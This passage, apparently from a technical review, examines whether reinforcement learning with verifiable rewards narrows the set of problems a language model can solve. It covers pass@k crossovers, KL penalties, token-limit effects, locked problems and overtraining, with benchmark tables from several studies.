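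Forward KL may still have a practical advantage, because the base model's responses can be sampled in advance and stored, which keeps solutions in the training data even after the current model stops producing them. Li and colleagues used this in a method called DPH-RL. They sampled eight responses to each training problem from the base model and set aside the problems it nearly always solved, with at least six correct responses for Llama and seven for Qwen. On these problems, they trained the model only to stay close to stored correct responses, using forward KL or the related Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. On the rest, they trained it on rewards with no penalty.

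They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries and tested it on Bird, which resembles the training data, and on Spider, which covers other databases. "Single answer" is the accuracy when the model always picks the most likely token.

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
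| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, JS divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On both Bird and Spider, DPH-RL's pass@16 fell below the base model's, but by less than GRPO's. Reverse KL did about as well as forward KL on Bird and clearly better than no penalty, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reverse KL speeds up narrowing. On Spider, reverse KL gave no protection at pass@16. For mathematics training, Li and colleagues averaged pass@k over several benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. The Llama model's average fell from 55.1 to 51.8 with GRPO, 49.6 with reverse KL and 54.4 with forward KL. A Qwen mathematics model improved with every method, from 65.4 to 67.7 with GRPO, 68.0 with reverse KL and 70.7 with the JS divergence.

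These experiments are stronger evidence for rehearsing stored solutions than for any particular divergence. The DPH-RL and reverse-KL runs also apply the penalty to different problems, and they differ in whether those problems carry a reward and whether the stored responses include wrong ones. The JS result in the table used a penalty weight of 0.2, against 0.01 for reverse KL. With a weight of 0.01, the JS version reached a pass@16 of only 68.1 on Bird, below reverse KL's 71.8, though the same weight may not make the two penalties equally strong. Li and colleagues also tested a version that applied both the JS penalty and rewards to every problem. Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, slightly above the base model, but single-answer accuracy dropped to 57.4, below plain GRPO.

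### When one strategy is better than another

Huang and colleagues' runs with KL and JS penalties still ended in a sharp loss of accuracy. They also prove a theorem that shows why fixed penalties can fail. The theorem treats each strategy as a single option with a fixed average reward. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough, relative to the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution puts almost all its probability on the best strategy. This holds for both reverse KL and JS divergence.

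The theorem doesn't apply when two strategies earn exactly the same reward, because that gap is then zero. In that case, the ideal solution under a KL penalty keeps the two strategies in the same proportions as the base model. The theorem therefore describes a preference for better strategies, and doesn't explain why training would drop one of two equally good ones.

With a weak KL penalty, though, the model can still use one strategy almost exclusively, even when another is nearly as successful. Suppose the base model uses two strategies equally often, one of which succeeds 80% of the time and the other 75%. In Huang and colleagues' setting, the ideal solution uses the better strategy 55% of the time at λ = 0.25 and 99.3% of the time at λ = 0.01.

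The result also depends on treating each strategy as a unit with a fixed success rate. If training can raise or lower the probability of each response separately, the ideal solution keeps the successful attempts from both strategies and discards the failures. At λ = 0.01, the better strategy would make up 80/155 of the responses, or about 52%. A real model lies between these cases. Training can improve how well it carries out a strategy, but on a new problem it has to choose one before it knows whether the attempt will succeed.

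## Does the trained model solve fewer problems than its base model?

A model that drops one of two solutions to a problem can still solve it, but a model that drops its only solution may fail where its base model could succeed. Researchers look for such losses by comparing the two models' pass@k at large k. Typically, they find a crossover, in which the trained model solves more problems than its base model when each gets a few attempts, but fewer when each gets many. Researchers disagree about how often crossovers really occur and what they imply about reasoning ability.

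### The base model catches up

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published the comparison that started the dispute. For mathematics, they used models from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection trained using GRPO and a reward for correctness alone. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which have strong AIME scores. They also tested two programming models and a vision-language model that they trained on geometry problems. Each trained model and its base model got the same prompt, with no worked examples. On the mathematics benchmarks, each model had between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem.

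Crossovers appeared in all three kinds of task. On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model started behind the trained model but led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. The Oat-Zero and DAPO models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME but fell behind them as k increased.

The lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model almost always solved and the number it never solved, so average accuracy can rise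 while coverage falls.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms, using 2,000 problems from the competition set Omni-MATH. They tested the results on 821 other problems from that set and on MATH-500:

| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
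| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The six algorithms gave similar results. At k = 256, three of them were slightly ahead of the base model on Omni-MATH and all six were on MATH-500, which doesn't fit the summary that base models consistently do better at large k. Training length mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, a net loss of about 36 problems.

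None of three simple adjustments removed the crossover. Increasing rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 raised pass@128 somewhat, but the base model still overtook the trained one. A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's made up only part of the difference.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

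A crossover shows that the base model reaches more problems in total. It doesn't show that every solution the trained model writes was already available to the base model. To test this, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the T tokens of a response the probabilities p₁, …, p_T, each based on the problem and the tokens before it, the perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

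$$\text{PPL} = (p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

The researchers collected 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model to each of two AIME problems. Judged by the base model's probabilities, the trained model's responses were about as predictable as the most predictable of the base model's own. The researchers concluded that the base model would be quite likely to produce such responses itself.

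This is weak evidence, both because it comes from only two problems and because perplexity averages over the whole response, so it can be low even when one step is very improbable. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would choose only once in 10,000 tries. That token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, so the solution would still look ordinary by this measure.

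The same study compared RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's responses. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k tested, while the RLVR-trained version did not. A model of this size can therefore acquire wider coverage, but the distilled model learned from a much stronger model's solutions, whereas the RLVR model had only its own attempts and a checker.

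Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods do not bring out fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that the trained model's reasoning ability remains bounded by its base model's. They left open whether reinforcement learning could go further, writing that current methods "have not fully realized the potential of reinforcement learning". They suggested larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as improvements, and researchers have since tested prolonged training and synthetic tasks. The evidence supports the claim about coverage better than the claim that every reasoning path already existed in the base model.

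### Problems kept, gained and lost

Taken literally, the second claim is true of any language model. As Wu and colleagues point out, a model gives at least a tiny probability to every token, and therefore to every finite solution its generation rules allow. Training can only change these probabilities, though it can raise a solution's probability from negligible to useful. Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as within a model's *empirical support* if at least one of a fixed number of responses passes the check.

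Each problem falls into one of four groups: both models solve it (preservation), only the trained model does (expansion), only the base model does (shrinkage), or neither does (out of support). The first three groups appear in the table as "kept", "gained" and "lost".

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
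| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

The first six models attempted mathematics, science and programming problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. Each of these models made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 at each of the others. OLMo-2 attempted only mathematics problems, 256 times each.

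Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of the differences are small enough to be chance. If a coin flip decided whether each changed problem was a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as Phi-4's 16 gains to 23 losses would occur about a third of the time. OLMo-2's 83 to 104 would not be very surprising either, and OVR-7B's 3 to 4 is no evidence of a difference. The splits for the two ProRL models and Skywork are far too uneven to be chance, and chance would not readily explain those for the two AceReason models either.

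Wu and colleagues summarize the counts with several rates. The retention rate is the share of the base model's solved problems that the trained model also solves, kept/(kept + lost), and it is between 93% and 99% for the first six models. The discovery rate is the share of the trained model's solved problems that are new, gained/(kept + gained), and it never exceeds 2% for those six. The discovery rate is low partly because a strong base model leaves few problems to discover. AceReason-7B gained 28 of the 633 problems that its base model had missed, or 4.4%, and lost 56 of the 2,771 that its base model had solved, or 2.0%. A missed problem was thus more likely to change status than a solved one, but losses outnumbered gains because the base model had solved far more problems than it had missed.

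The effect of training varied by task. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, although both the base model and ProRL solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised the single-attempt rate from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% of the problems and ProRL solved 30%. On three other tasks, version 1 of ProRL kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts shown.

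They also compared RLVR with SFT, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset. After SFT, coverage at 256 attempts was equal to or higher than the base model's on all six mathematics benchmarks. After RLVR with DAPO, it was lower than the base model's on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the SFT model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model scored 55.2%, the SFT model 66.9% and the base model 63.2%. SFT had worked solutions to imitate, so this comparison, like the one with distillation, shows that the loss is avoidable but not that RLVR could avoid it from rewards alone.

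Coverage can also rise before it falls. In a DAPO run on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, coverage of Minerva and the 2025 AIME rose above its starting level at some intermediate checkpoints but ended below it. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. This agrees with the longer GRPO run of Yue and colleagues, so whether the trained model or its base solves more problems can depend on how long training lasts.

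### The lucky-guess objection

All these counts are based only on whether the final answer is right. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this overstates base models' ability, because they often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one example, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square, makes a second mistake about where the diagonals meet, and still arrives at the correct answer of 480.

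The objection is strongest at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of about 64%. A language model can guess better than that, because it can rule out implausible answers.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts a response as a success only if it has both a correct final answer and a sound chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer). Suppose 4 of 8 responses have the right answer, but only one of those four has sound reasoning. Ordinary pass@4 is then 0.99, while CoT-Pass@4 is 0.50.

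Wen and colleagues applied CoT-Pass@K to DAPO-32B and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on five mathematics benchmarks. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and in some cases overtook it. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and another competition set, the difference was less apparent because the base model also quickly found solutions with valid reasoning. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's many physics problems and free-form answers, which differ from the mathematics problems with whole-number answers in DAPO's training data.

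There were too many responses to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged them. It checked each response three times, and the results are given under three rules for accepting a response: at least one check approves, most approve, or all approve. The trained model's AIME scores remained high even when all three checks had to approve. Repeating the check reduces the effect of random errors, but if the judge consistently misreads a certain kind of argument, all three checks can be wrong.

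Wrong rejections hurt a model most when its sound solutions are rare. If a judge wrongly rejects a third of all sound solutions, a model with only one sound solution to a problem loses credit for it a third of the time, while a model with 100 still gets credit. At large K, the base model's advantage comes from such rare successes. The judge's instructions also list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, which may count against a terse but valid solution. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, but they concentrated on those where the base model's reasoning was flawed, so their checks can't show how often the judge rejected a sound solution. Wrong approvals would have the opposite effect, helping whichever model guesses more.

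They also offer a theorem to explain why outcome rewards can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's responses to a problem use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. The success rate is then 26%. With many rollouts, GRPO gives sound responses an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36, so on average it reinforces sound reasoning. This holds whenever sound reasoning is more likely to produce the right answer. But the theorem covers only averages on training problems. An unsound response that happens to be right still gets an advantage of +1.69, and the theorem doesn't rule out that the model loses its only sound solution to some other problem.

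In a reproduction of the DAPO run, the share of correct answers backed by sound reasoning rose from the start of training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read correct solutions to the hardest problems, and they also removed the AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 problems had a similar shape. Yue and colleagues also found crossovers in programming, where lucky guesses are rare, whereas Wen and colleagues applied CoT-Pass@K only to mathematics.

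The objection therefore explains part of the base model's apparent strength on the AIME, but the general pattern remains. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues reported their nine-point gap, training didn't improve results on the stricter measure either.

### Whether the curves really cross

Both sides had taken the crossings in the plots as fact. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asks whether the data establish them. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two curves on the same problems:

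$$D(k) = \text{pass@}k^{\text{trained}} - \text{pass@}k^{\text{base}}$$

A crossover requires D(k) to be positive at some k and negative at a larger one. An ordinary 95% error bar covers the true value at a single k, so it can't support a claim about two values of k at once. Scanning a curve from k = 1 to k = 128 for a dip below zero also gives many chances to find one by luck.

The usual correction for many tests is too strict here because it doesn't account for the overlap between estimates. In one of Yang's simulations, it halved the chance of detecting a real loss. The estimates at k = 100 and k = 101, for example, reuse the same responses and are almost identical, so a long run of negative values adds little evidence to the first one. Separate error bars for the two models also don't account for both having attempted the same problems, and much of the uncertainty in each curve comes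 from how hard those problems happen to be.

Yang instead calculates the difference for each problem and then repeatedly reweights the problems at random. Within each reweighting, a problem keeps the same weight at every k, which preserves the overlap between neighbouring estimates. The spread of the reweighted curves gives a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. The data support a crossover only if the entire band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

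Yang tested nine public RLVR models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. The estimated curves crossed in six comparisons, but only one model met the criterion, and only narrowly. For that model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from SimpleRL-Zoo, the band fell below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It no longer met the criterion after a correction for testing several models.

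Four of the nine models came from the original comparison by Yue and colleagues. In the new test's estimates, all four scored below their base models, by 2.5, 1.7 and 2.1 points at k = 128 for the three Qwen models. These estimates suggest the same direction as the original results, but the evidence is too weak to establish a decline. The new test also used different problems, half from MATH-500 and half from another model's training data, so it doesn't overturn the original results on other benchmarks.

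The nine-point gap on Minerva, in particular, is hard to attribute to chance. With 128 attempts per model, it is a net loss of about 24 of the 272 problems. A loss that large would be within the normal range of chance only if about 150 problems, more than half the benchmark, were solved by one model but not the other. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the gap is an example picked from many comparisons.

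### How token limits distort the comparison

Evaluations cap the length of a response, and a response that reaches the cap before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer or less disciplined responses than their trained versions, so a low cap penalizes them more. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with RLVR from a distilled DeepSeek model, on the same 1,000 problems with three caps:

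| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at the largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible but unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | supported |

Raising the cap on response length so that the base model could finish its answers removed more than half of the trained model's apparent lead at k = 1. The low cap had also hidden the trained model's deficit at larger k, because it reduced the base model's correct answers at every k.

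A short token limit can also make trained models look worse than their base model. On programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL both had a higher pass@1 than their base model, and neither showed a supported loss. With a 2,000-token limit, the limit cut off half of the base model's responses and 61–82% of the trained models', and both trained models had a lower pass@k than the base model at every k up to 64.

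Raising the token cap doesn't always help. The Qwen2.5-1.5B base model failed to finish 78% of its responses at 8,000 tokens and 77% at 32,000. The cap also can't explain the results for the three larger Qwen models from SimpleRL-Zoo, because it cut off less than 2% of responses from either the base or the trained models.

### Two crossovers and two open cases

For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, and set the token limit at about 32,000. Each model made 128 attempts per problem.

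| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Supported crossover | Range for the first k with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes | 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes | 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no | not established |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no | not established |

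The two smaller models' losses are real but modest, at about 21 and 22 problems net. The cap still cut off 7.8% of their base model's responses but less than 1% of their own, so the true losses are probably larger. DeepScaleR's crossover would still be supported if up to 83% of the base model's failed cut-off responses had turned out correct, but above that share the trained model's early lead would be uncertain. Yang checked only final answers in this test, so some of the base model's rare successes may still rest on faulty reasoning.

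The results for the two larger models don't rule out a small loss. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and detecting a small loss reliably takes many problems. For ProRL at the 16,000-token limit, Yang simulated data with a true loss of 0.9 points at k = 256. With 1,000 problems, the test detected the loss only 21% of the time and confirmed a crossover only 14% of the time. Reaching 80% power for detecting the loss would take about 8,000 problems. A negative result was therefore the most likely outcome even if the loss was real, and ProRL did show a supported loss on the new problems.

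More problems help much more than more attempts at each one. The uncertainty in D(k) has two sources:

$$\text{Var}\{\hat{D}(k)\} = \frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\text{problems}} + V_{\text{sampling}}\right)$$

Here m is the number of problems, V_problems measures how much the true difference varies from problem to problem, and V_sampling is the noise from a limited number of responses. Adding problems reduces the whole sum, but adding responses reduces only V_sampling. In simulations of DeepScaleR at the 16,000-token limit, about a million responses gave 88% power when spread over 4,000 problems and 49% when spread over 1,000. Benchmarks such as the AIME, with 30 problems, can't settle a difference of a few points however many responses researchers draw.

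The tests of the larger models also stop at k = 128, and a crossover can come later, as it did near k = 200 in separate training runs by Yang. Wu and colleagues sampled thousands of attempts per problem. In their counts for mathematics alone, Skywork gained 2 problems and lost 34, so it probably falls behind its base model at higher k, despite nearly tying with it at k = 128. Some of that loss may come from unfinished responses, because Skywork was the only one of the four models that hit the 32,000-token limit more often than its base model did. AceReason-7B gained 5 mathematics problems and lost 9, a difference too small to show whether it lost coverage.

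## Which problems are lost, and why

A pass@k curve averages over problems, and individual problems can move in opposite directions. In Yang's tests, ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Luck can't explain this difference, because when Yang divided the attempts into two halves of 64, ProRL solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and never solved the second.

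### Equally hard problems, opposite results

Unequal effects like these can lower pass@k even when training raises the average success rate. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and training raises nine of them to 6% but drops the tenth to zero. The average success rate rises from 2% to 5.4%. The last row of the table shows the result if all ten problems had risen to 5.4% instead.

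| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Nine problems at 6%, one at zero | 0.054 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All ten problems at 5.4% | 0.054 | 0.43 | 0.996 | 1.00 |

With 200 attempts, the base model solves nearly every problem, so raising a problem's success rate from 2% to 6% adds almost nothing to the score, while losing a problem removes a tenth of it. The chance of failing all k attempts, (1 − q)^k, is a convex function of the success rate q for any k above 1, so by Jensen's inequality, spreading out the success rates without changing their average raises the average chance of failing all k attempts.

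Problems with the same success rate before training can have different success rates afterwards. A common picture of RLVR omits this spread, assuming that the starting rate determines the final one, with easy problems improving and the hardest ones getting worse. Yang tested this assumption by fitting a single curve relating the two rates and measuring each problem's deviation from it in two separate halves of the data. If the curve were right, the two deviations would be unrelated, apart from small errors in the fit. For ProRL, their correlation was 0.89. Yang rejected the single curve in all 20 comparisons, including some with programming problems and some with models from outside the Qwen family.

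The conclusion about hard problems depends on whether the fit allows for spread. For a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, the single curve fitted to ProRL predicts a success rate of about 0.3% after training, while a fit that allows for spread predicts an average of about 7%. The single curve is so low because it is also fitted to the problems that dropped to zero. On the hardest problems, a more flexible fit puts the average slightly below the base model's, so the improvement doesn't extend to every level of difficulty.

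Yang then removed the spread from the flexible fit by giving each problem the average result for problems of the same starting difficulty. ProRL's crossover disappeared. DeepScaleR has the same base model, and its crossover moved from 23 attempts to 51. Spread therefore accounts for all of ProRL's crossover and part of DeepScaleR's.

### The locked problems

Yang calls a problem locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 locked problems out of the 1,060 competition problems (3.1%). DeepScaleR also solved 12 problems that the base model had missed, and ProRL solved 11, so their net losses were 21 and 22. The larger AceReason-7B had 14 locked problems but solved 22 that its base model had missed, a net gain of eight.

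From these counts and similar ones in other runs, Yang concludes that 2–3% of problems cause the whole loss at large k. Removing the 33 locked problems turned a deficit of about two percentage points at k = 128 into a lead of about one. But removing them was bound to produce a lead, because with 128 attempts per model, the difference at k = 128 is the number of new problems minus the number of locked ones, divided by the total.

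A fairer control removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model solved, chosen without using the trained model's results. This set included 18 of DeepScaleR's locked problems and 14 of ProRL's. The deficits shrank to 0.3 and 0.8 points, and both crossings remained visible, though DeepScaleR's no longer had statistical support. Difficulty therefore predicts some of the losses, but far from all.

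Some problems probably appear locked only because of bad luck. The base model had solved about half of the problems locked for DeepScaleR only once in 128 attempts, and a model with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 128 would fail 128 times in a row 37% of the time. Luck also produces some apparent gains. Yang checked this by sampling more answers to 22 problems that were locked for ProRL in an earlier test, where the base model had solved each between 1 and 18 times in 256 attempts. After 4,352 attempts per problem, ProRL still had not solved 13 of them.

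On the locked problems, the trained models tend to repeat one wrong answer. More than 99% of DeepScaleR's responses to its 33 locked problems ended normally with a final answer, and a second, more lenient check found no correct answers the first had missed. On a typical locked problem, the most common wrong answer made up 51% of responses, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the model still solved. In ProRL's earlier test, the average was 88%. DeepScaleR's most common wrong answer was also the base model's about half the time.

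One problem is to find the volume that remains when every point within 3/5 of a corner is removed from a cube with sides of length 1, where distance is the sum of the distances along the three edge directions. The region removed at each corner has volume 9/250, so subtracting eight of these from 1 gives 89/125. But 3/5 + 3/5 is more than 1, so neighbouring regions overlap, and the correct answer is 179/250. The base model gave the correct answer once in 128 attempts, while DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of 128. In at least two of these responses, DeepScaleR identified the overlap but then wrongly dismissed it.

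Yang suggests that whether a model gets better or worse at a problem during training depends on how the base model's wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the base model has a 10% success rate on two problems. On the first, all its wrong responses give the same answer, and on the second they are spread evenly over 90 answers. If training sharpened the model by squaring each answer's probability and rescaling, the success rate would fall to about 1% on the first problem and rise to 53% on the second, even before the reward had any effect. This would explain why success rates diverge on problems that start out equally hard. However, the ideal solution under an ordinary KL penalty doesn't square the probabilities, so something else would have to cause the sharpening.

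Yang proposes that GRPO amplifies the most common wrong answer when a group contains no correct rollout. But the advantages in such a group are all zero, so the rewards cannot do this directly. DeepScaleR was also never trained on the 1,060 competition problems, so its losses on them must come from tendencies it learned on other problems, perhaps including a tendency to rely on the simplest calculation.

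### Supplying part of a correct solution

To find out where the trained model goes wrong, Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model and let it continue. The test used nine of the 13 problems that had gone unsolved in 4,352 attempts. For each problem, Yang varied the length of the beginning and sampled 32 continuations at each length.

| Tokens supplied | Correct continuations | Success rate |
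|---|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 at each length | 0% |
| 512 | 2 of 288 | 0.7% |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 | 2.3% |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 | 17.2% |

One problem produced 32 of the 44 successes at the longest length, and without it the success rate would be 5.4%. Five problems had no success at any length. Yang concludes that the wrong answer influences the whole course of the solution, since the model rarely recovered even when given a nearly complete one. "Nearly complete" overstates how much the model was given, because the median solution was 5,813 tokens long and the decisive step may often come in the last third. The experiment also did not test the base model from the same points. If the base model usually failed from there too, the low recovery rate would be weak evidence about the effect of RLVR.

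Yang's result seems to conflict with the Countdown results of Zhou and Li, who found narrowing concentrated at the first number and operation. Supplying a few words in Countdown could recover a solution that the model no longer started, but supplying 128 tokens in Yang's test recovered nothing.

The two studies mostly concern different failures. Zhou and Li asked why a model stops using alternative solutions, often on problems it still solves another way. Their Countdown solutions are about a dozen tokens long, and the first step determines much of the rest. Yang chose problems that the model no longer solved at all. Solutions to these run to thousands of tokens and can go wrong at many points after the opening. In the cube problem, the model goes wrong when it dismisses the overlap, and no choice of opening would prevent that.

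*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) took eight problems that its base and RL-trained models had each failed 16 times and made the base model begin its responses with "Alright, I". Only 3 of 128 responses were correct. The opening words matter little on problems this hard, although this test examined a base model's failures, not solutions lost in training.

### GRPO and imitation from the same starting model

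Public models differ in their data, training length and algorithms, so Yang also trained five models from one starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO. Three of these had a weak KL penalty and 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per problem, and the fourth had 4 rollouts and a penalty ten times weaker. The fifth model used SFT. Yang tested each model with 256 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems, then with 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 that at least one model found hard.

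| Training | First k behind the base model | Problems ahead or behind at k = 4,096 | 95% band, in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, 4 rollouts, weaker KL | 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| SFT | never | +24 | +7 to +41 |

All four GRPO models stayed behind the base model after crossing, but the uncertainty bands on their differences from it all include zero at k = 4,096. Only the run with 8 rollouts has a statistically supported crossover, somewhere between k = 95 and k = 791. The agreement among the four runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Yang compared them all with the same base-model responses, and an unusually lucky set would put all four behind. The SFT model's lead is clearer, since its band stays above zero at every k.

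At k = 1 the order was reversed. GRPO with 8 rollouts gained 23 percentage points over the base model and SFT gained 12.

Answers narrowed much more under GRPO than under SFT. On a separate set of 1,000 problems, the base model gave an average of 18.2 distinct answers per problem in 256 attempts, compared with 8.6 for the SFT model and 4.0 to 4.4 for the GRPO models. The most common answer made up 51% of the base model's responses, 69% of the SFT model's and 83–85% of the GRPO models'. Some of this reflects fewer mistakes, but on seven problems that the base and SFT models could solve, each of the four GRPO models failed all 256 attempts. One of these problems required a guaranteed bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a random quantity is to fall far from its average. The base model gave the right bound once, and the SFT model gave it 39 times. More than 80% of the GRPO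 models' responses used a normal approximation instead.

These runs don't isolate the effect of learning from a model's own rollouts, because the training data differed too. GRPO trained on 8,000 problems with only their final answers, while SFT trained for three epochs on the 1,405 of them that came with reference solutions. Training was also short, at 100 updates for GRPO and 132 for SFT.

### Updates on problems that are already solved

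If lost problems suffer from what a model learns elsewhere, it matters which problems the updates come from. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most updates go to problems where there is no coverage left to gain. Raising a problem's success rate p by a small amount raises its pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

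For k = 256, this is 256 at p = 0 but about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. A model that gets one of eight rollouts right therefore seems to have nothing more to gain on that problem at large k. Training still updates the model on that problem, which makes the favoured solutions even more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes raised the share of problems with at least seven of eight rollouts correct from 16% to 64%. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

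In a more direct test, they allowed updates only from problems with a chosen number of correct rollouts. Training only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower it. With no correct rollouts to reinforce, the updates could only make the sampled wrong responses less likely, which left more probability for all other responses. Standard GRPO skips these problems, where coverage could improve most.

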